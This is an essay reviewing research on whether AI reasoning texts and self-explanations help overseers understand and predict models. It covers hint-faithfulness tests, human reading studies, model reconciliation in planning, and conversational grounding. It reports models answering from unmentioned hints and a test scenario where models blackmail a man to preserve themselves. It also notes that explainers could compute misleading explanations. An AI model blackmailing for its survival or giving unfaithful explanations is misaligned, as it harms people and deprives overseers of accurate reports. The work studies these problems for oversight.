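Evidence that reasoning text can misdescribe a model's process goes back at least to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Chen and colleagues studied models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). A typical test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question. Models then choose the hinted answer more often, even when their reasoning text never mentions the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that newer models follow such hints less often, so the test reveals less about them.

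In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced how a hint influences a model's answer when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. They gave a small reasoning model questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. Then they copied its opening sentences into a new prompt without the hint and let the model continue from there 100 times.

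The more sentences the researchers copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. With the hint, the model also wrote "Wait" 30 percent less often, so it seems to have questioned itself less. An overseer who checked such a text line by line might accept every step. The steps do lead to the answer, but the text leaves out why the model took those steps and not others.

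Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer a reason why reasoning text can produce an answer without explaining it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each time it starts afresh from the text so far:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here Sₖ is the text after k tokens, M(Sₖ) is the token the model M produces from that text, and ⊕ means adding the token to the end. Only the text passes from one round to the next. The paper compares this to someone who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. That person would write down whatever helped them continue, leave out most of their thinking, and perhaps use a private code.

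The same paper illustrates both possibilities with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. A program that has written 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 can use them to work out the next number, 42, but the list does not show the formula. Another program could add 10 to each number when writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and work just as well, but anyone who took those numbers at face value would be wrong. The example shows that useful text need not be a faithful explanation, but it is not evidence that language models use such codes.

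Sometimes overseers have hardly any text to read. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### What 80 readers made of reasoning text

Three of the same researchers had already tested whether people can tell which parts of a reasoning text affect what comes later. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), they used 15 school maths problems and two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which solved all of them. They looked for dependencies between sentences as follows:

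1. Split a model's reasoning text into sentences and choose one as the target.
2. Delete one earlier sentence, keep everything else up to the target, and have the model write the next sentence again.
3. Have another language model rate how similar the new sentence is in meaning to the original target. A score of 2 or less out of 10 counts as a change, and 8 or more as no change. Scores in between do not count.
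4. Repeat this for the other earlier sentences, except the one just before the target, which the model would simply write again.

In symbols, the target sₜ depends on an earlier sentence s꜀ if

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀)

where q is the maths problem, M gives the model's next sentence, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The researchers turned off random variation in the models' output, so only the deletion could change the result. They also checked 200 of the similarity ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

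They then wrote 50 multiple-choice questions. Each showed a reasoning text up to the target, with four earlier sentences marked, and asked which one the target depended on. Of the four, only the correct sentence changed the target when deleted. As a hint, participants saw how the replacement sentence began.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. The target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

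- A, a remark that James is doing sprints
- B, a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D, "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, although B looks right because it contains the fact that the target repeats. Deleting B makes no difference, presumably because the model can still get the 60 metres from the problem. Without C, the model continues with "So first, maybe I should find" and starts planning instead of listing another fact. Levy and colleagues do not report how many people chose each option.

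The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus. They averaged 29 percent correct, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12 to 48 percent. They got 37.8 percent right on DeepSeek-R1's texts but 20.9 percent on Qwen's, which is below chance.

Scores had no significant relationship with level of education, a science or engineering background, how often people used AI or whether they had seen reasoning text before. People spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and taking longer did not help.

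Agreement between readers did not reliably indicate a correct choice. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence. According to the results section, that sentence was correct on 40 percent of them, or ten questions. The abstract gives 42 percent, which is impossible with 25 questions.

### What deleting a sentence measures

These scores would be alarming if deletion showed what a model relied on to solve the problem. But Levy and colleagues measured only how deletion affected the next sentence, not the final answer, and some of their questions suggest that deletion can affect the two differently.

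In one example, DeepSeek-R1 works out that 16 glasses cost $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" The most popular choice was the sentence that calculates the discounted price, but the correct choice was the opening line, "Okay, let's see." Deleting that line removes the check, and the model goes straight on to state the total, but the line contains no reason to doubt the sum.

In another example, which most people got right, the model has to find 25 percent of 16. Without the sentence that announces this calculation, the model multiplies by 0.25 instead of dividing by 4. This counts as a change, although both methods give 4.

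Deletion can also miss steps the model relies on, because reasoning texts repeat themselves. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that models that lost an important step could still use the remaining steps to reach the correct answer. Macar and colleagues found that a deleted idea often returns a few sentences later.

The experiment therefore shows that people cannot tell what prompts a model's next sentence. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reaches its answer. A better test would ask readers to find the steps that change the final answer when removed.

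Other measurements give the critics some support. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), Lee, Agarwal and colleagues used language models to map how the sentences in 1,260 reasoning texts relate when read as ordinary English, such as which premise leads to which conclusion. For one model's work on competition maths problems, they also measured how much the model relied on each sentence when producing later ones, by blocking its access to that sentence and recording how much its probabilities for the later sentences changed. This measure predicted the links on the map hardly better than assuming that each sentence depends on the ones closest to it.

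However, the measures also disagree with one another. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of blocking in *Thought Anchors* with a method that has the model repeatedly rewrite everything from a given sentence onwards. Over 20 reasoning texts, the average rank correlation between the two methods was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences close together. They note that the methods measure partly different things and that the second is noisy. Even so, a reader who scores badly by one measure might do better by another.

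Bogdan and colleagues also found that sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step affected the final answer more than calculations did. Readers who skip a sentence like "Let me break this down step by step" as filler may therefore miss something that influenced the answer.

The best evidence that models can use their written steps to reach an answer comes from a simpler task. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small models a list of facts about invented words and had them follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down each result. In a second run, they changed one fact so that one step had a different result. They then copied the model's internal activity at that step into the original run, without changing the written words. If the final answer switched to exactly the one the altered step implied, the model must have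 been using that step.

With Qwen3-4B, this happened for 77 percent of steps, compared with about 11 percent when the researchers copied the activity to a random place. Changing the fact in the prompt switched the answer only 83 percent of the time, so 77 percent is close to the highest rate possible with this method. Editing the written step switched the answer 88 percent of the time, which suggests the usual text-editing tests overstate how far models rely on their own steps. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less, and its figure fell from 68 percent on two-step chains to 30 percent on six-step chains.

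Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man called Kyle by threatening to reveal his affair. The models' reasoning includes lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which seem to reveal a motive. The researchers had four models rewrite their reasoning until that idea no longer appeared, and the models' decisions hardly changed. Removing the sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect on their decisions.

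An overseer may thus understand the line about survival correctly and still be wrong about why the model acted. The experiment shows that the line did not have the influence on the model's action that it appears to have. It does not rule out self-preservation as a motive, because a model could tend to protect itself whether or not it writes about it.

Overseers can still learn something from the text about which steps are likely to be correct. Lee and colleagues studied reasoning models' comments on their own earlier steps in maths and science problems. The steps were correct 78 percent of the time when the models commented favourably on them, 66 percent when they expressed uncertainty and 46 percent when they criticised them. But errors were a poor sign of a wrong answer. Only about 14 percent of faulty steps contributed to a wrong answer, mostly because the models abandoned the rest.

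### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Even an incomplete explanation could help an overseer predict what the system will do next. Mayne and colleagues tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from 2025 or earlier. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second AI model, the predictor, then predicts the first model's answer for another patient who differs in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it.

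The researchers measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 100 percent means the explanation made every prediction correct, and a negative gain means it made predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.05 percent, which is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, or a gain of about 35 percent. Over 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics, every model's explanations improved predictions, with gains from 11 to 37 percent. Gains could not have reached 100 percent, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, whose gain was 36 percent, the highest possible gain was about 78 percent.

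Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whether or not it describes what the model did. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by another model that had given the same answer. The other model came from a different family, such as Claude 4.5 in place of GPT-5.

| Models explained | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
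| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than an outsider's every time, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models know something about themselves that an outsider cannot work out from their answers. That seems right, but the advantage is small, since an outsider's explanation produced 88 to 95 percent as much gain. Either the models decide in similar ways, so that one model's reasons are roughly true of another, or most of the benefit comes from something other than self-knowledge.

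Part of the effect seems to come from explanations making predictors less likely to expect the first model's answer to change. When the answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17 to 39 percent of cases without an explanation, depending on the predictor, and in 12 to 20 percent with one.

The averages also hide some serious failures. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, though some may have been wrong without it too. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that when the numbers were equal it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

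Reading that explanation more carefully would not have helped, because the stated principle does not fit the second choice. Explanations helped least with predictions about such dilemmas, with an average gain of 6 percent, compared with 43 percent for diagnosing diabetes. For some smaller models, explanations made predictions about the dilemmas worse.

Mayne and colleagues also compared self-explanations with reasoning text, using the Qwen models. The self-explanations helped predictors more, although they averaged 135 words and the reasoning texts averaged 722. This may be because the models were explicitly asked to name the important factors in their self-explanations, or because the predictors had trouble finding those factors in a long text. The result gives overseers a reason not to assume that the rawer text is more informative.

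### Human predictors gain much less

All the predictors in that study were AI models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth gave 28 people a similar test. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question. In a second phase they also saw GPT-4's explanation, which was either its reasoning text or a justification written afterwards.

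Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may have come from familiarity with the task, because the explanations came in the second phase. But if most of it came from the explanations, then the explanations made people much more confident in predictions that were hardly more accurate.

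The comments people wrote suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One person read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would call police work dangerous.

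Hong and Roth gave the same kind of test to two AI judges, using explanations from GPT-4 and two other models. The weaker judge improved by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one by about 15. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the judges could decline to predict, so some of their improvement may have come from guessing more often. Still, a judge's prediction matched the human one only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A high score from AI predictors is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a person.

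If the difference between AI and human readers is real, it counts against the view that untrue explanations are the whole problem. An explanation that improves an AI reader's predictions must contain some information about the model's behaviour. People who gain nothing from it have missed that information, perhaps because they read it with different expectations. The fourth account fits GPT-5.2's moral principle well, but it does not explain why the same explanation would help one reader and not another.

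### Wrong explanations for correct answers

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether an untrue explanation can do harm even when the system's answer is right. They asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each person classified six buildings alone, then 12 more with whatever help their group received, then another six alone. Finally, the participants described each style in their own words.

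GPT-4o supplied the help, and its classifications were always correct. It also gave one group correct explanations. The researchers had it give another group explanations that pointed to features visible in the picture but linked them to the wrong style. Each of the four groups had 40 people.

| Help in the main task | Correct in the main task | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
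|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Correct answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Correct answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Correct answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People shown wrong explanations did significantly worse in the main task than people shown correct ones, because they more often overruled advice that was right. Afterwards, they misclassified 37 percent of the buildings, compared with 28 percent for those shown correct explanations. They also gave the least accurate descriptions of the styles.

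The abstract reports that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task later, but the results are less clear. The nine-point gap between the two groups that saw explanations could be chance (p = 0.085), and people who had seen wrong explanations still did better than those who had received no help. Their descriptions were significantly worse only than those of people who had seen the answers without explanations (p = 0.046). So the firmest result about later understanding is that giving people an answer with a wrong explanation can be worse than giving them the answer alone.

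Spitzer and colleagues checked the explanations against architectural facts but did not examine how GPT-4o recognised the buildings. Its correct explanations may have been just as unfaithful to that process as the wrong ones. This would not matter to a student learning about Art Deco, but an overseer could learn a good deal of true architecture from the explanations and still be unable to predict which buildings GPT-4o will get wrong.

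## Can an explainer work out what its overseer is missing?

Even a faithful explanation has to supply the facts its reader lacks. An explainer who knew everything the reader believed could calculate which facts those were. Researchers at Arizona State University have worked on this calculation since 2017 under the name *model reconciliation*. Model reconciliation is still the most exact treatment of explanation between parties who know different things.

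### Changing the overseer's model

The method comes from automated planning, in which a system looks for the sequence of actions that reaches a goal at the lowest total cost. A planning model lists the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, with what each action requires, changes and costs. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) objected in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that AI systems had mostly justified their plans in terms of the systems' own models, and compared this practice to a soliloquy. Someone with a different model can follow every step of such a justification and still think another plan is better.

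Their system therefore holds two models, its own and an estimate of the human's. An explanation is a set of changes that bring the human's model closer to the system's, after which the system's plan is also the best one there:

C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E)

Here π is the system's plan, H is the estimate of the human's model and E is the set of changes. C(π, H + E) is the plan's cost in the changed model, and C*(H + E) is the cost of the best plan in that model.

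*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book on the group's research, defines the two kinds of explanation that matter most here. A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of changes that meets the condition. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest set that will still meet it whatever else the human later learns from the system's model.

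Suppose a robot has to cross a damaged building and takes route B, at a cost of 9. The overseer thinks route A, at a cost of 5, is open, but rubble blocks it. The overseer also doesn't know about route C, which has a cost of 7 and a locked door that the robot has no key for.

| What the overseer knows | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the old map | 5 | 9 | unknown | A |
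| Rubble blocks A | impassable | 9 | unknown | B |
| Rubble blocks A, and C exists | impassable | 9 | 7 | C |
| Rubble blocks A, C exists, and C needs a key that the robot lacks | impassable | 9 | impassable | B |

"Rubble blocks A" is a minimally complete explanation for the robot's choice of B. It stops working if the overseer finds C on a newer floor plan, because B then looks like a mistake even though everything the overseer has learned is true. The minimally monotonic explanation adds that C needs a key the robot lacks. Once the overseer knows that too, nothing else in the robot's model can make B look wrong.

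To find the shorter explanation, the system starts from its estimate of the human's model and tries adding true facts one at a time, then in pairs and so on, until its plan is the best one in that model. To find the longer one, it starts from its own model and looks for the largest set of facts the human doesn't need. Both searches can be slow because the system has to solve a planning problem for each combination it tests.

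The longer explanation does not always contain the shorter one. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of the Fetch robot, which must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves. To someone who doesn't know this, tucking looks like a wasted step. Telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain it. But if they later learn that moving also requires a lowered body, they will expect a separate action to lower it. The longer explanation, which still holds after they learn this, is that moving requires a lowered body and that tucking the arm lowers it. It doesn't include the need for a tucked arm.

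Both kinds of explanation cover only why the system chose this plan over any other, and they can leave the rest of the overseer's model wrong. If the overseer already thinks B is best because cleaners close A on Mondays, the minimally complete explanation is empty. The overseer may then send another robot down A on Tuesday.

The changes also only move the person's beliefs towards the system's. This suits a robot that has seen the rubble, but it is a serious limitation for oversight, where the system's model may be the faulty one. The pneumonia model lacked a fact about intensive care that the doctors knew, so moving the doctors' beliefs towards the model would have made those beliefs less accurate. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) allow for mistakes on both sides. They use "uncommon ground" for the beliefs that a person and a system do not share, and argue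 that an explanation should show these differences so that the person can correct either the system or themselves.

A system that can calculate which true statements will make its plan look best could also calculate which false ones would. Sreedharan and colleagues discuss this use of the method at length.

### What people did with these explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested model reconciliation with people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, their second paper with that main title. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, a robot was inside a damaged building, and a human commander outside had an outdated map.

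In the first study, 22 people played the robot, and each explained 12 plans. For each plan, they saw the true map next to the commander's map, and marked changes on the commander's map to show that the plan would work and was the best available. Twelve people received only these instructions and mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were also asked to use as little information as possible, and mostly produced minimally complete explanations.

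People can therefore find such explanations without a computer, but they don't seem to prefer them unless asked to be brief. The maps differed in only a few places and nobody had to hurry, so marking every difference took little effort. Participants were more convinced that the map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written notes, and some compared the plan's cost with that of other routes.

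In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 plans was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could ask for an explanation, which took 5 points off their score, or skip the map with no change to their score. The explanation was a minimally complete one, a list of all the differences between the maps, or a list of only those that affected the plan's own actions.

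On some maps, this last kind of explanation showed that the plan would work but not that it was the best. For those maps, the researchers counted "workable" as the right answer, even though the plan was the best. This tested for misreading in the strict sense, because participants had to conclude exactly what the explanation supported. Chakraborti and colleagues report that people were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice" with all three kinds.

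That is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group without explanations. Its counts are also inconsistent, since 27 people with 12 maps each make 324 cases, but the paper reports how often people asked for explanations across 447 cases. More importantly, the robot had a perfect estimate of the commander's model because the experimenters had drawn both maps.

Even a perfect estimate of what people knew did not fully predict when they wanted an explanation. Participants asked for one about a third of the time when the plan was the best on their own map. The researchers suggest that the scoring made people cautious, and that people cannot always tell which route is best. An explainer may therefore know exactly which facts a person has without knowing what they will conclude from them.

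The robot could also avoid explaining itself by choosing a plan that the commander already expected, but in this setting that meant a lot of unnecessary travel. These plans had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best plans, which needed an explanation of 2.5 facts on average. Compromise plans needed one fact and had a cost of 8.5.

### Estimating what the overseer believes

Outside an experiment, nobody gives the system a copy of the overseer's background model. A survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), notes that the original work assumed the human model was known. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for robots that assist people, because describing everything they believe would be too cumbersome for users.

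One response is to prepare for several possible overseers. Sreedharan and colleagues define the *robustness* of an explanation as the probability that it will work:

R(E) = sum of P(m) over every model m in which E makes the plan best

where m is one of the models that the human might have and P(m) is its probability. In the route example, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the overseer knows about C but not about the key. Saying only that rubble blocks A then has a robustness of 0.7, and mentioning the key as well raises it to 1. An explanation with a robustness of 1 is called *conformant*.

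With k uncertain facts there are 2ᵏ possible models, so four uncertain facts give 16. The system can check only the two extremes instead of testing them all. In the strictest model, every doubtful obstacle is real and every doubtful shortcut is missing. In the most permissive model, the reverse is true. If a plan works in the strictest model and is the best in the most permissive one, it must be the best in all of them, because it also works in every model in between and no better plan is possible in any of them.

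Conformant explanations often include things the person already knows, which the system can avoid by asking questions first. If the overseer has never heard of route C, for example, the robot need not mention the key. Sreedharan and colleagues admit that exploiting someone's ignorance in this way could count as lying by omission. Also, a robot that asks "Do you know about route C?" reveals that route C exists, and then has to mention the key after all.

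The system could instead explain everything to everyone, but Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021), in *Not all users are the same*, found a drawback to explaining too much. They had 40 people supervise a simulated rescue robot and gave each person one of five sets of false beliefs. Some, for instance, believed that the robot did not need to refuel and that puddles could damage it. The participants marked each of the robot's steps as expected or unexpected.

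For half of the participants, the robot used these marks to infer each person's false beliefs and chose its explanations accordingly. The other half received conformant explanations, meant to satisfy all five kinds of supervisor at once. At the end, people with personalised explanations still found an average of 0.65 steps unexpected, compared with 1.45 in the other group. The personalised group also scored 3.45 out of 4 on a quiz about the task, compared with 2.6, and finished in 101 seconds instead of 120.

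In principle, the conformant explanations also contained every fact that each person needed, so the extra facts probably got in the way. But the experiment's design favoured personalisation. The researchers had assigned each participant one of five types, so everyone fitted a type, and the robot had learned to recognise the types from simulated supervisors with exactly the same beliefs.

Real overseers are not labelled by type, so researchers have proposed several ways to learn about them. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) uses judgments from similar people about which of the system's steps make sense. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) starts by treating all possible human models as equally likely and revises the probabilities as the person argues with the system. The 2026 work on assistive robots uses a language model to predict, from a person's question, how that person's model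 differs from the robot's. This may be risky, because GPT-4.1 badly overestimated the chemistry students.

An explainer can tell from a question that something surprised the user, but often can't tell what it was. Spillner and colleagues imagine a household robot that puts a birthday cake on the patio because the cake must stay cool and is too big for the fridge. The user asks why the cake is outside. "It needs to stay cool" is true but useless, because the user already knows that and expected to find the cake in the fridge. The user may not realise that the cake is too big for the fridge, may not know how cold it is outside, or may think that food doesn't belong on a patio. Spillner and colleagues propose that the robot remember earlier interactions with the user and mention the fact the user is least likely to know.

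All these estimates are limited because the system can only consider possibilities its designers allowed for. Suppose the overseer is counting on a basement passage that has flooded, and the robot's list of possible beliefs doesn't include that passage. The robot will calculate a robustness of 1, and the explanation will still fail. At least the overseer can object in this case, since B looks like a poor choice. The overseer who accepts B because of the cleaners has no reason to object, so the robot gets no sign that anything is wrong.

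Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* that in some settings an explainer should not try to model the reader. When a worker hands off a task, nobody may yet know who will take over, so any model of that person would be an "unverifiable estimate". Their system instead reconciles the computer's log of the task with the outgoing worker's own report, tracks where each fact came from, and flags contradictions.

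They tested it on 13 unfinished tasks from a game in which players fetched items and messages for patients. Reports based on both records preserved more useful information than reports based on either record alone, and contained far less misinformation than reports from a language model that received the same records without the reconciliation step. But nobody used the reports to take over a task. The researchers also valued each fact by the effort it would take to rediscover, which in effect replaces the model of the reader with a very simple assumption that the reader doesn't know the fact yet.

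### When the two sides use different terms

Model reconciliation also needs both sides to describe the world in the same terms. Adding "C needs a key" to the overseer's model does nothing unless that model already includes keys. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* explicitly assumes that the person and the system share a vocabulary. They may not share one if the system uses concepts that people have no words for. Sreedharan and colleagues mention, as one remedy, having the system learn to translate its internal representations into terms that both sides have agreed on.

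A poor translation can make the robot's estimate of the overseer's model wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose the robot avoids A because a neural network has learned to associate a certain pattern in the robot's wheel sensors with getting stuck. The closest term on the agreed list is "unstable", so the robot reports that A is unstable and updates its estimate. According to that estimate, the overseer now understands why B is best. But the overseer takes "unstable" to mean that the ceiling might fall, and keeps a rescue team out of a corridor that people could safely walk through.

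The robot has no reason to revise its estimate, because the overseer has accepted the plan. Teaching the overseer the robot's concept would avoid the misleading word. But the chess grandmasters needed examples and practice to learn such concepts, and they still missed some of AlphaZero's moves.

### Ordering an explanation for one reader

A system can also learn about a reader from how they have interpreted things before, without listing their beliefs. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, used this information only to order the sentences in an explanation.

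In August and September 2026, 122 people read about an outdoor activity, a meal-kit service, a phone plan and a home-cleaning service. Each description contained six kinds of information, such as price, availability and how to get there. They then explained in their own words how they interpreted each situation. Software estimated which kinds of information each person had used, how prominent each kind was and which kinds they mentioned together.

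Later in September, the same people read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each came with six fixed sentences, one for each kind of information, and only their order varied. A simple rule ordered the sentences by how prominent each kind of information had been in the person's writing, with the most prominent first. It then moved the two kinds the person had most often mentioned together next to each other. This second step changed only 28 of the 122 orders, so the order depended mostly on prominence.

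Every participant saw one recommendation in each of four conditions. In one condition, the same rule used another participant's writing, and in another it used the average of the other 121 participants. In the fourth, a small language model, Mistral 7B, chose the order after receiving the reader's own profile, the recommendation and the six sentences.

The comprehension test was two multiple-choice questions, which readers answered after the explanation had disappeared from the screen. One asked for a fact, and the other required combining at least two pieces of information.

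| Basis for the order | All questions correct | Factual questions | Combining information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's own writing, simple rule | 86.5% | 89.3% | 83.6% |
| Reader's own writing, language model | 73.0% | 81.1% | 64.8% |
| Another person's writing, simple rule | 66.0% | 72.1% | 59.8% |
| Average of the other participants, simple rule | 63.9% | 68.9% | 59.0% |

The comparison with another person's writing is the most informative, because both conditions used the same rule and the same sentences. It suggests the benefit came from matching the order to the individual reader. The advantage over the language model is harder to interpret, because the model also had information about the subject of the recommendation and could produce a different order each time. For the concert, the model's order did slightly better than the reader's own, at 78.3 percent compared with 73.4 percent.

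Rearranging six short sentences cut the share of wrong answers from about 35 percent to 13.5 percent, with little difference in reading time. That is a surprisingly large effect for such a small change, and it needs replication. Munduku and Negre acknowledge that the questions tested memory as well as understanding.

The result has limited relevance to overseers because participants learned about a concert or a cooking class, not how a system had chosen it. The profiles also recorded what people tend to write about rather than what they do not know.

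### Explanation as a search for shared concepts

Model reconciliation starts with an estimate of what the listener believes. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) consider an explainer who doesn't know which concepts the listener shares and has to find a shared one by trial and error. They conclude that explanation can fail even when both parties are honest, rational and have knowledge in common, because it can be sensible to give up before finding what they share.

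One example is an engineer who has to explain a diagnostic system to a doctor during a short consultation. The system is a random forest, which combines the answers of many simple decision trees. The doctor knows about seeking second opinions, which would be a good place to start, but the engineer may begin with the mathematics and run out of time.

In the model, the explainer has a network of N concepts, one of which needs explaining. The listener shares K of the others. At each step, the explainer tries one concept, and the explanation succeeds as soon as the listener recognises one. Truong and colleagues make most of the other conditions as favourable as possible. Both parties want the explanation to succeed and communicate perfectly, and the listener accepts any chain of reasoning, however long. Every concept is linked to every other, so any shared concept will do. The average number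 of attempts needed is then

N / (K + 1)

With 300 concepts, the explainer needs 150 attempts on average if it shares one of them with the listener, about 27 if they share ten, and about six if they share 50. When they share very few concepts, sharing a few more therefore greatly reduces the number of attempts.

According to Truong and colleagues, the parties should stop when the chance that the next attempt succeeds, multiplied by the benefit of success, no longer exceeds the cost of that attempt. Each failure also suggests that the parties have less in common than they thought.

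Suppose the explainer knows nothing about the overlap and treats every value of K as equally likely. The first attempt then has a 1 in 2 chance of success, and each failure lowers the chance for the next attempt, to 1 in 3, then 1 in 4 and so on. If the burden of each attempt is a tenth of the benefit of success, the explainer should stop after eight failures. If the parties in fact share ten of the other 299 concepts, the explainer will give up too early about 76 percent of the time.

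The conclusion therefore follows from the assumptions, but how often explanation fails depends on how wrong the explainer's expectations are. An explainer who treats every value of K as equally likely expects the listener to share about half of the concepts, but this listener shares 3 percent. If every value of K were equally likely, eight failures in a row would happen only one time in nine.

The stopping rule also leads parties to give up too early when they know they have something in common. Suppose they know that they share exactly one of 100 concepts, and each attempt to find it takes effort equal to 1.5 percent of the benefit of finding it. The first attempt has only a 1 percent chance of success, so under the rule they would not start. But each failure rules out a concept, so they would find the shared one in 50.5 attempts on average. That effort equals about 76 percent of the benefit,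 so the search is worthwhile.

The least realistic assumption is that the explainer can only try concepts one by one. In conversation, a single reply can rule out many concepts, as when the experts on New York realised almost immediately that their partners were novices. The engineer could ask, for example, what the doctor does when a diagnosis is uncertain. If each question could halve the number of candidates, nine questions would be enough to find one shared concept among 299, whereas trial and error takes 150 attempts on average.

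Truong and colleagues argue that real explanation is harder than their model suggests, because people's concepts are not all linked. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish their stronger claim that people may always have to trust complex AI systems instead of understanding them. The model includes no data on people, and better ways of searching could make up for the missing links.

In the model, an explanation also succeeds once the listener recognises a concept that links to the new one. The engineer might say that a random forest is like asking many doctors for a second opinion. The doctor might agree and conclude that the trees are as independent as specialists from different hospitals. But all the trees were trained on the same patients' records, so they could all make the same mistake about asthma, and their agreement would reassure the doctor.

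## Does conversation between people and language models build common ground?

If a doctor is told that a random forest is like asking many doctors for a second opinion, they can ask whether the trees all learned from the same patients. The answer would reveal the comparison's weakness. People often repair misunderstandings this way, and a chat lets an overseer try it with a language model. But the model also has to help, for example by asking when a request is unclear.

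### How often models check that they have understood

To measure whether a conversation builds common ground, researchers count *grounding acts*, the moves that test or signal understanding. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) counts three kinds: clarifying questions about what the other person meant, follow-up questions that ask for more about something already clear, and acknowledgements such as "I see".

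"Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations" used 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. GPT-3.5 wrote a replacement for each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, based on the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then labelled both versions. On average, the model's messages were 77.5 percent less likely to contain a grounding act, such as a clarifying question. Human supporters asked a follow-up question in 28 percent of their messages and a clarifying question in 3 percent, while the model asked follow-up questions in 11 percent and no clarifying questions. In the English lessons, however, the model asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did.

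A model could close such a gap by asking questions at random, which would only annoy people, so the researchers also measured whether the model used each act at the same points as the human, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. When they instructed GPT-3.5 to ask more, follow-up questions rose to 42 percent of its messages to people seeking support, well above the human rate. Agreement on when to ask them rose from 12 to 26, compared with 36 between two people. For clarifying questions, agreement stayed no better than chance.

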